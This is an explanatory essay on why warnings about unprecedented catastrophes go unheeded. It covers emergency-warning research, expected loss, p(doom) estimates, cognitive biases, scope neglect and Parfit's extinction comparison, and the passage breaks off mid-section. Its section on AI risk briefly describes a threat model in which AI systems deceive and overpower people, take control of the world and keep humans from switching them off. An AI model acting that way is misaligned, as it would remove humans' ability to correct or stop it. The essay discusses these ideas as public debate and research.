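# Why warnings about distant technological catastrophes are hard to believe, and how enthusiasts and worried minorities have shaped the public debate on AI

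## What a warning about an unprecedented catastrophe asks people to believe

A warning about an unprecedented catastrophe is a claim that something that has never happened could happen, and that people should act to prevent it. Since the mid-twentieth century, scientists and philosophers have given such warnings about nuclear war, ozone depletion, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). The gravest warnings are about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

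Writers often compare the people who give these warnings to Cassandra, a Trojan princess in Greek myth. The god Apollo gave her the power to foresee the future and then, after she rejected him, cursed her so that nobody would believe her. The comparison is popular with people who feel ignored, but it is flawed because people who hear a real warning can't be sure it is right, whereas anyone who knows the myth knows that Cassandra is. Many predictions of doom have been wrong.

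### From hearing a warning to acting on it

Most research on how people respond to warnings deals with floods, hurricanes, chemical spills and similar emergencies. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviews more than 200 studies of such emergencies and describes a rough sequence. People hear the warning, interpret it, decide whether to believe it and whether it applies to them and their families, and then decide what to do. Their interpretation may differ from what the sender meant. One resident takes a flood warning to mean a wall of water while another expects ankle-deep water, and a 50% chance sounds like a certainty to some and unlikely to others. Even after people decide what to do, something may stop them, as when a family that has decided to leave stays to look for a missing pet. Not everyone follows this order, and some people skip steps.

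When a danger may be decades away, the sequence needs one more step, in which people rank it above other problems. A flood warning interrupts whatever people are doing, but a warning about the 2040s has to compete with rent, illness, wars and the next election, so people can believe it fully without ever putting it first. Researchers call an issue's rank among the problems people think about its salience, which is different from how worried people say they are when asked. People must therefore notice a warning, understand it, believe it, feel that it matters to them, rank it above other problems and act on it. A warning can fail at any of these steps, and later sections explain failures at different ones.

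People also check a warning before acting on it. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) uses the term "milling" for the time people spend asking others about an alert before they do anything, and reports that it happens whatever the hazard and whoever sends the alert. People also look for signs of the danger, and a flood warning is easier to believe when they see heavy rain or neighbours loading their cars. Somebody who hears that a technology may end humanity in twenty years sees no comparable signs. This extends the research by analogy, since the studies cover dangers that are hours or days away. Even for those dangers, some common beliefs about warnings have held up poorly. Mileti and Sorensen concluded, for instance, that nobody had proved that the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms lead people to disbelieve a true one, applies to warnings in general.

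### Why a successful warning can look like a false one

A warning of this kind is conditional. It is true if the disaster would happen unless people acted, and false if it would not happen even if they did nothing. People can heed or ignore a true warning or a false one, so there are four outcomes.

| | People heed the warning | People ignore the warning |
|---|---|---|
| **The warning is true** | They prevent the disaster, if their measures work | The disaster happens |
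| **The warning is false** | No disaster; they have paid for precautions they did not need | No disaster, and no cost |

In the left-hand column, people spent money, put up with inconvenience and then saw no catastrophe, whether the warning was true or false. To tell the two cases apart, they would have to work out what would have happened if they had done nothing.

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) that the more an audience believes a warning beforehand, the less credit the people who gave it get afterwards. His example came from a critic who had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as exaggerated because the predicted disaster never arrived. It never arrived partly because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to reduce the chemicals that destroy ozone. People still disagree in the same way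 about the year 2000 computer problem, which arose because many older programs stored years as two digits and could have misread 2000 as 1900. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *The hidden asymmetry in personal preparedness*, one commenter insists that the problem was real and that engineers fixed it, but the post's author grants only that this may well be so.

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists when the disaster they predicted doesn't happen. The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes him: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." Anyone whose prediction fails can use this defence, including people who were wrong, so it needs to be checked by asking whether people acted and whether what they did could have removed the danger. Both are true of ozone, so the defence is fair to the people who warned about it.

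If prevention is invisible, politicians have little reason to pay for it, and some evidence suggests that they neglect it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US election returns with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although the paper estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about 15 dollars of later damage.

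In a newer study, Nicholas Short, Martin Gilens and Tali Mendelberg dispute the usual conclusion that voters prefer relief. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a follow-up in 2023. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief when they had to choose, and that a majority wanted more spent on prevention even if that meant, for example, higher taxes. The researchers also found support for prevention in referendums. They object that the 2009 study inferred what voters want from how they voted, without asking them. Both results can be right, because surveys and ballot measures ask people about prevention directly, whereas people judging politicians on election day have no reason to notice a flood that didn't happen. On that reading, the public doesn't object to prevention but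 gives politicians little credit for it afterwards.

### No past cases and no second chance

Floods recur, so towns can learn from the losses of others that ignored a warning. In *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper that set out the modern definition of the term, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humanity has learned to handle nearly every danger it knows in this way. Car accidents, epidemics, earthquakes and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl have all happened, many of them often, and people have built their habits and institutions around them by trial and error. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be in a position to apply the lesson, so precautions have to come before the first one.

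A warning about human extinction is hard to support because extinction has never happened to us. Someone who warns of a hurricane can point to the last one, but a warning of extinction can rest only on an argument about how it might happen and on smaller events that may or may not resemble it. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker reassurance than it seems, since people can look back only on histories in which they survived.

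Bostrom also gives the example of the first atomic bomb test. Some of those involved worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know was impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people have to act on what they know, and given what they knew then, there was some chance of catastrophe. A sceptic could draw a different but compatible lesson, that clever people with a frightening theory and no past cases can worry about something impossible.

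### Expected loss

The standard argument for taking an unlikely disaster seriously uses expected loss, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

Suppose traffic kills about 3 people a year in a town below a dam. Engineers estimate that the dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any one year, and a failure would kill 8,000 people. The expected loss from the dam is 8,000 × 1/1,000, or 8 deaths a year. Most residents will live out their lives without seeing the dam fail. Even so, repairs that halved the chance of failure would save 4 lives a year on average, more than the town could save by ending traffic deaths.

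Existential risks are the extreme case, because the loss includes everyone alive and, on many views, everyone who might have lived later. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom argued that even a fairly small reduction in the risk therefore has enormous expected value under many theories of value.

The expected loss is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. If the engineers were wrong, and the true chance of failure is 1 in 100,000, the dam's expected loss drops to 0.08 deaths a year and the town should fix its roads first. Engineers can check their estimate against other dams, but there are no past human extinctions to study, and when the whole human future is at stake, almost any probability above zero seems to justify almost any precaution. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging: a stranger promises or threatens something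 so vast that, by expected value, the listener should hand over the money, however unlikely the story. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, noting that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasion. A warning of extinction therefore needs some reason to think that the probability is more than negligible, and most of the argument about AI is over whether it is.

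### The warning about AI, and three camps

The warning is roughly that companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, and might lose control of it. Engineers train such a system rather than writing out its aims line by line, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that it will pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Holden Karnofsky, who formerly ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on what might follow. The systems could develop aims that nobody intended, deceive and overpower people where that serves those aims, and eventually take control of the world. "Aim" implies no malice or feeling here; Karnofsky compares the systems to a chess program that "aims" for checkmate. People might die out, or survive with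 no further say in their future, and a system cleverer than its makers might leave them no chance to switch it off and try again.

Enthusiasts expect AI's benefits to far outweigh its dangers and want companies to build it fast. Some call themselves accelerationists. The investor Marc Andreessen, one of the best known, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero.

The worried minority, whom their opponents call doomers, are the researchers and commentators who warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. Hinton and Bengio brought the warnings wide publicity in 2023, and the warnings drew a new burst of attention in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic.

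Critics who focus on present harms argue that the damage AI does now, such as misinformation and lost jobs, matters most, and that talk of extinction is speculation or promotion. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how the dispute between this "AI ethics" community and the "AI safety" community, which focuses on existential threats, sometimes ends in personal and very public confrontations.

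A person can belong to more than one of these groups, for example by fearing both misinformation now and loss of control later. Some of the people building AI fastest have also given the warning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects statements from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and have each called AI a possible threat to civilisation or to humanity's existence.

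Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview programme, into separate premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed over forecasts and over what causes what, but rarely over present facts. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argued on the programme that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues also found that pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against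 5.47 on average. The gap is small and comes from the guests of one podcast, but it is consistent with pessimists having no past case to point to and therefore having to argue each step.

### p(doom)

People in this debate often ask one another to state their p(doom), which is their probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term seems to have begun in a 2009 LessWrong comment as shorthand among people who already discussed the subject, and it spread in 2023.

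An insurer who puts the yearly chance of a house fire at 1 in 400 has counted houses and fires, but there is no comparable record to count when estimating p(doom) for AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom), and that each figure is one person's judgement about how fast AI will develop, how hard alignment will be and how well governments will cope. Two careful people can look at the same evidence and reach very different numbers without either making an arithmetic mistake.

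Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Their answers ran from 0% to 100%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so half the researchers said 5% or less, while a smaller number of high answers pulled the average up. The organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience a slightly different version of the question beforehand, and the mean was 50.5%. Those people had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, and they answered more than two years after the researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 241 language models, given the researchers' question,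 had a median answer of 10% and varied far less than the humans. This is weak evidence about the risk itself, because the models learned from much the same human writing and their answers are hardly 241 separate opinions.

Some have tried to make estimates of AI risk more reliable by using reference classes, which are sets of past events that resemble the one in question. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used them to estimate the share of human-controlled resources that would pass to AI able to match human abilities. The estimates ranged from 5% to 60% depending on the class, with a lower chance of extinction, and the method still required several subjective judgments. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such figures speculation presented as measurement and say governments should not base policy on them. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may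 be the best evidence available but says analysts have other ways to deal with uncertainty than asking for a probability. Defenders of the figures reply that "a serious risk" can mean 1% to one listener and 60% to another, and that a number at least makes the disagreement visible.

Two people's estimates can be compared only if both are answering the same question. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is usually listed with a p(doom) of 50%, but that figure was his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of extinction as a result of building it at about 20%. Hinton has given two figures for the same question. His own reasoning leads him to more than 50%, but he lowers this to between 10% and 20% after allowing for the views of others who are less worried.

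## Dangers that are far off and have never happened

Someone who puts p(doom) close to zero may have studied the arguments and found them weak. But psychologists have also described habits of mind that could lead people to play down any distant or unprecedented danger, however good the arguments that it is real. Four that often come up in discussions of catastrophic risk concern memory, learning from experience, delay and fast growth. Writers tend not to distinguish them, although a person can have one without the others and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

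### What people can remember

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named this shortcut the availability heuristic, asked people in 1973 whether R appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. R is more common as the third letter, but most people chose the first, because words like "rope" come to mind more easily than words like "park".

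Judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind works when memory is a fair sample of the world, but often it isn't. In a 1978 study, people judged that accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease actually killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that such errors closely matched how heavily two newspapers had covered each cause of death.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known members of the worried minority, applied this research to human extinction in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), which became a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. His main example is flooding. Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains, wrote in 1962 that they seemed "very much prisoners of their experience". They treated the worst flood they had recently seen as the worst they needed to worry about. Later researchers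 found that dams and levees could increase average yearly flood losses. Because the barriers stopped the small, regular floods, people felt safe and took fewer precautions, and the rare flood that got through did enough damage to raise the average.

Yudkowsky infers, by analogy with people who live on flood plains, that people probably underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened. He acknowledged that nobody had yet done experiments on how people think about existential risks. The analogy is also loose, because people on a flood plain remember smaller floods, and there is no smaller version of human extinction to remember.

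People who can't recall an AI catastrophe may draw on films instead. Yudkowsky complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films almost as if they were historical cases. Davies and Roy-Stang, in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), expect the availability heuristic to work in both directions. People may underrate a catastrophe because they can't recall one, but they may also overrate the danger of AI after watching a film about killer robots or reading a run of headlines about doom. The paper reviews earlier research and proposes experiments on AI but reports none. There is good evidence that memory distorts judgements of risk, but nobody can tell from the heuristic alone whether it makes people too calm about AI or too afraid of it.

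### Living with a risk and reading about it

Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough will read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Their doctor knows the same figure but has also seen many children have the injection without trouble. That experience may lead the doctor and the parents to disagree about the vaccine.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested this idea on 100 students in Israel. Half of them read the odds of several gambles and chose between them. The other half saw only two buttons on a screen. They could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice for real money.

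One of the six problems resembles deciding whether to buy insurance. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is a slightly larger average loss of 3.2 points. Among students who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had sampled the outcomes by pressing the buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes mattered more than their probability justified, while those who sampled chose as if they mattered less.

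Much of this comes from small samples. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times, or about seven times per button. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that comes up 10% of the time (0.9^7 = 0.48). In the insurance-like problem, 12 of the 25 students saw the big loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 then took the gamble, compared with only 6 of the other 13. The students also gave more weight to recent presses than to early ones, and recent presses were unlikely to include a rare event.

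If a town has a 1% chance of a great flood each year, someone who has lived there for 50 years has a 61% chance of never having seen one. When a danger has never happened anywhere, nobody has any experience of it.

This mechanism differs from availability, which affects how likely people think something is. Hertwig and colleagues measured how much a rare outcome counted in people's choices, and argued that it could count for too little even when people would state its probability correctly. A resident may know the official flood risk and still never buy insurance.

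Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that sampling error, rather than anything psychological, might explain the whole result. A student who never saw the big loss was reasoning sensibly from an unlucky sample. Barron and Ursino (2013), who report this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that some underweighting remains after allowing for sampling error.

The largest review of the evidence, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), partly supports both sides. It pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap averaged about 10 percentage points, much less than in the 2004 experiment. It was about 20 points when one option was safe, and on one of the two measures it almost disappeared when both were risky. Small samples were the largest cause of the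 gap. When people decided for themselves how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. Some of the gap remained even when the researchers had almost eliminated sampling error.

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, used this research to explain why the public worried less about climate change than climate scientists did. Few Americans had noticed serious effects in their own lives. Scientists who worked in the Arctic or on Pacific islands had seen such effects, and their training also made them more willing to trust statistics and models. Weber argued that people usually follow their feelings about a danger when those feelings conflict with their analysis.

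This is harder to apply to a catastrophe that nobody has experienced. People know of extinction only through descriptions, and in the experiments they gave too much weight to rare outcomes that were described to them. On that evidence, hearing of a 5% chance of extinction should alarm people more than is warranted. Weber would probably reply that a number stirs little feeling compared with a lifetime in which nothing went wrong. That may be right, but a simpler possibility is that people who shrug at the figure don't believe it. The students had no reason to doubt the odds on their screens, because the experimenters had set them, but people can doubt a figure for AI catastrophe because nobody has set those odds.

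### Losses in the distant future

Discounting a future loss means giving it less weight because it comes later. Economists usually discount at a constant yearly rate *r*, so a loss *t* years away keeps 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of its weight.

| Years until the loss | Weight at 1% a year | Weight at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 38% |
| 50 | 61% | 9% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.8% |

Two planners can therefore agree on every fact about a disaster 100 years away, yet one will think it worth spending almost fifty times as much as the other to prevent it. A small difference in the discount rate matters far less over 20 years. Discounting at these rates might explain indifference to the climate of 2126, but it can't explain much indifference to an AI catastrophe in the 2040s.

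Discounting future bills makes sense because a smaller sum put in the bank today will grow to cover them. Whether to discount future deaths too is a moral question, and many philosophers deny that a death matters less because it happens later.

Most people do not discount at a constant rate. Weber explains that they mark a cost or benefit down sharply if it moves from today to next year, but very little if it moves from five years away to six. Researchers call this hyperbolic discounting, and it helps to explain procrastination. Cutting emissions means giving something up now for a benefit much later, so people would rather start next year, and when next year comes they feel the same. Weber adds that the term mostly restates this behaviour without explaining it.

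Discounting a distant harm is different from doubting that it will happen. Suppose scientists warn of a disaster that will kill a million people in 100 years. One listener is certain that it will happen but discounts it at 5% a year, so she counts it as about 7,600 deaths today. Another doesn't discount at all but thinks there is only a 0.76% chance that the scientists are right, so his expected loss is also 7,600 deaths. Both would support the same spending on prevention, so asking people only how much they would pay wouldn't reveal whether they discount the disaster or doubt it. Better evidence would change his mind but not hers, because she already believes the warning. If the scientists announced that the disaster would come next year, she would be alarmed, but he would still think that it probably wasn't coming.

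### Growth that keeps doubling

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large something will become when it multiplies by the same factor in each period.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. After three years it has reached 8, having risen by 4 in the last year. Someone who expects it to keep rising by 4 a year will predict 36 after ten years, but it will be 1,024. If the quantity becomes dangerous at 1,000, then after seven years it is only 128, about an eighth of the way there, yet it will reach the dangerous level in less than three more years.

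Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed in 1975 that people greatly underestimate exponential growth when they extend a series of figures by intuition. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that later research found the same bias in highly educated people, including some who knew about it. Unlike discounting, which affects how much weight people give to the future, this bias affects when they expect a danger to arrive. It doesn't depend on memory, since people can make the mistake with all the figures in front of them.

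Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public on AI, argue that the bias weakens warnings about it. Many of these warnings, including the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predict that AI will speed up the development of its successors. Trippenbach and colleagues say the scenario feels unrealistic to readers who have no intuition for that kind of growth, and so is easy to dismiss.

They did not test this, and readers may instead understand doubling but doubt that it will last. Epidemics, for example, grow exponentially until they run short of people to infect. In an experiment, the researcher chooses the series and so knows the right answer. With AI, people disagree about which curve progress will follow, and being good at extending curves does not settle that. Someone who underestimates growth in the laboratory could still be right that AI progress will slow down.

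### Psychological distance

Construal-level theory, a popular theory developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, holds that people think more abstractly about psychologically distant events, meaning those that feel far away in time, place, social closeness or likelihood. A year before a friend's wedding, they think about love and celebration, and the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there. Weber drew on the theory to suggest that people picture coastal flooding in 50 years too abstractly to feel much emotion about it, while the sacrifices needed to prevent it are concrete and immediate.

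The idea appealed to people who write about climate change because it seemed to explain why the pictures they had long used of polar bears on melting ice left audiences unmoved. The psychologist Ben Newell, in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), notes that the Australian Psychological Society recommends emphasizing local effects, such as the growing number of very hot days in a town. The climate news site Grist found similar advice in a handbook for members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

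Most people may never have thought that climate change was far away. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed the evidence, including 27 opinion polls from around the world, and concluded that most people see climate change as happening now and close by. As early as 1997, 48% of Americans said in a Gallup poll cited by Grist that global warming had already begun. In a 2019 poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries, 41% thought that climate change was a very serious threat to their own country within 20 years.

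The mistaken belief that people see climate change as distant may come partly from careless citation. Anne van Valkengoed told Grist that authors often cite a 2011 paper as evidence for it. Yet more than half of the British people in that paper's survey expected to see effects where they lived.

These polls measured what people believe, not how salient the danger is to them, but the review also found that people who see climate change as more distant do not reliably do less about it. In some studies, people who thought of it as affecting faraway places were more eager for action. Messages that make climate change seem closer do not reliably increase action either.

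An AI catastrophe may still feel distant because, unlike climate change, it has no early effects that everyone accepts as the start of it. The climate polls don't measure whether people see AI this way, but they do show that researchers need to ask people before assuming that distance is the obstacle.

The theory itself is also in doubt. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026), tested it on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. They varied one kind of distance at a time and recorded whether people described everyday actions by their purpose, which counts as abstract, or by the steps involved. They measured effects in standard deviations, which compare the difference between two groups with the spread within them. The original study of distance in time had found a large effect, 0.92, but the new one found 0.08. The effect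 of distance in place fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and likelihood had no clear effect. Social distance seemed to make people think less abstractly, the opposite of the prediction, but that result disappeared when the researchers corrected for a flaw in the questionnaire.

Defenders of the theory dispute this conclusion. Their commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes the result to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak attempts to make events seem near or far. It also reports that a reanalysis of some of the data and a new study both found that distance in time affects abstraction. However, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate when repeated with larger samples.

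Even if the defenders are right, the advice to make climate change feel closer doesn't follow. Calderon and colleagues tested whether distance makes people think more abstractly, but not whether it affects their behaviour. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* argues that, under the theory, bringing climate change closer should change how people reach a decision but not how willing they are to act. Newell has used psychological distance in his own talks because it starts conversations, but he warns against mistaking a good story for a scientific explanation.

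### Using biases to explain away disagreement

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe could use this list to argue that people who don't fear it are biased, but a sceptic could point to biases that exaggerate the danger. Films and headlines make catastrophe easy to imagine, and people often give too much weight to small probabilities they read about. Detail can also make a prediction seem more likely than it is. Yudkowsky describes a study in which one group of professional analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. For the same reason, people could overestimate the likelihood of a long, vivid story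 about how AI takes over, or of a long, detailed account of why everything will be fine.

Yudkowsky's chapter is mostly a catalogue of biases, such as scope neglect, which is responding about equally to harms of very different size. Someone who knows many biases can easily find one that fits an opponent, and he warns readers not to use the catalogue this way. He cites experiments by Taber and Lodge in which people who knew more about politics were more prone to argue away evidence they disliked, and he worries that learning about biases will do the same to his readers. He advises starting with an opponent's factual errors, and says that if there are none, the opponent's psychology doesn't matter. For example, whether AI will improve gradually or very suddenly is a technical question, and studying the people who disagree about it can't answer it.

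This limits how far the experiments can go in explaining disbelief about AI. Researchers could call the students' choices mistaken because the odds of every gamble were known. Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, so an expert who gives a low figure could be both biased and correct. The biases are more useful for making predictions. If people are calm about AI because no disaster comes to mind, their estimates of the danger should jump after a vivid accident, even one that reveals little about the risk of extinction. Such an accident should make little difference to people who are calm because they have examined the arguments and rejected them.

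Yudkowsky applied the warning to himself. He had once given a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018. By 2006 he thought this forecast was "complete gibberish" and could no longer say where he had got the numbers.

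## Why larger catastrophes do not get larger responses

If two disasters are equally likely and one would kill a thousand times as many people, its expected loss is a thousand times as large, but people often respond to both in much the same way. Psychologists call this scope neglect. Some attribute it to how people handle large numbers, and others to how little people feel for large groups of victims. People also disagree morally about what would make human extinction bad.

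### Paying to save birds

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the best-known example of scope neglect. The researchers told about 1,200 shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls that migrating birds were dying in ponds of waste oil, and asked the most their households would pay, through higher prices, for nets to keep the birds out. Some shoppers read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so people offered only a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds. The median offer was $25 in every group.

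Nobody had to pay. Exxon had commissioned the research after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when it expected the authorities to use such surveys to put a price on the damage.

In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), the economist Richard Carson, who defends such surveys, pointed out a flaw. The researchers had also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so shoppers who paid attention to the percentages would have seen three small problems of similar size. Some may also have been thinking about the price of nets. In focus groups before the survey, many people had guessed what a scheme would cost instead of saying what it was worth to them, and the researchers reworded the question to discourage this.

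Carson identified more than 30 other tests and argued that surveys can usually avoid scope neglect if they describe clearly what people would be paying for, but the question isn't settled. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked Norwegians about preventing oil spills of four sizes, and the results of their main analysis were ambiguous.

### Psychic numbing

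Psychic numbing is a loss of feeling in the face of mass death or suffering. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton coined the term to describe how rescue workers at Hiroshima shut off their emotions so they could keep working. The psychologist Paul Slovic used the concept in a 2007 paper, *If I look at the mass I will never act*, to explain why decent people ignore genocide.

Slovic thought feeling might grow more and more slowly as the number of victims rises, much as a light four times as strong can look only twice as bright. If feelings about deaths followed the same pattern, a disaster that killed a thousand times as many people would feel only about 32 times as bad. He also proposed a model in which feeling falls as the number rises, so that people feel most for a single victim, a little less for two, and almost nothing once the victims become a statistic.

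Psychic numbing is a claim about what people feel, and it is one possible explanation for scope neglect, which is a pattern in how they respond. A shopper who offers $25 to any good cause can neglect scope without being numb. The harsher model also predicts that larger disasters will get smaller responses, which did not happen with the birds.

The evidence for that model is mixed. Slovic relied partly on an experiment in which people gave more to Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, than to millions of hungry Africans described in statistics. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) reported that compassion may begin to decline with the second child in need. But when Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment in 2024, they found no effect, according to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of repeated studies. *Victim identifiability, number of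 victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) found that details about a particular child changed what people felt but did not make them offer more. However, *Epidemiology of compassion* cites a meta-analysis of 41 studies, which found a weaker response to larger groups of victims.

People pay more attention to the number of victims when they can compare groups of different sizes. In one experiment Slovic describes, people gave more to one sick child than others gave to a group of eight, but when people had to choose between helping one child and helping the other seven, 69% chose the seven. Meier, in *Compassion for all*, found that larger groups of victims raised more money on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where people see many appeals side by side. Moche and colleagues got a similar effect by asking people what they would give to one poor child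 before asking what they would give to 20. In their first study, this almost doubled the average offer for the 20.

All these experiments are about strangers who need help. Extinction would also kill the participants and everyone they love, so a theory about sympathy for strangers may explain little about how people respond to it.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the biggest difference was between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because humanity could recover only from the first.

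Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on 1,251 British people. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and 99% dying with 80% dying, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Most people ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. When those people were asked which difference was greater, only 23% chose the one between 80% dying and everyone dying, which the researchers counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

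The other 77% were not necessarily neglecting scope. With 8 billion people alive, the catastrophe that kills 80% would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill only another 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts only those deaths should give the answer most people gave. Parfit's answer depends on also counting people who would otherwise have lived later. Schubert and colleagues quote Nick Bostrom's estimate, which he called conservative, of at least 10^16 future lives, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

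The researchers asked other participants altered versions of the question and then repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | People can no longer have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
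| Long term | A note asks people to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | Humanity, if it survives, has a long and extremely happy future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterility versions test whether sympathy for the victims draws attention away from the future. Most people feel less sympathy for zebras than for other people, and in the sterility version humanity ends without anyone being killed. In Britain, each version roughly doubled the share of people who agreed with Parfit. In the United States, the increase in the sterility version was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The zebra result could also be because people care about zebras mainly as a species and about humans mainly as individuals.

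The long-term version describes the same catastrophes but adds a note that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from losing everyone. The higher share suggests that many people in the control group had not thought about recovery, though the note may also hint at the answer the researchers want. Even with the note, half the British participants disagreed with Parfit.

The last version also describes an extremely good future, so comparing it with the long-term version shows roughly how much the quality of the future matters. The comparison is imperfect because participants given the last version are told that humanity will recover after losing 80% of its people, whereas those given the long-term version are told only that it could. Most people don't expect a future this good. In a separate survey by the same researchers, Americans thought the future would be about as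 good as the present.

Schubert and colleagues also gave the control version to people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes in the usual order, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. The worried minority and the general public can therefore agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree about how bad it would be.

### How likely extinction must be to come first

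In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people about the probability of human extinction. They ran five online studies between 2022 and 2024, four in the United States and one in China. About two-thirds of participants in both countries said extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad.

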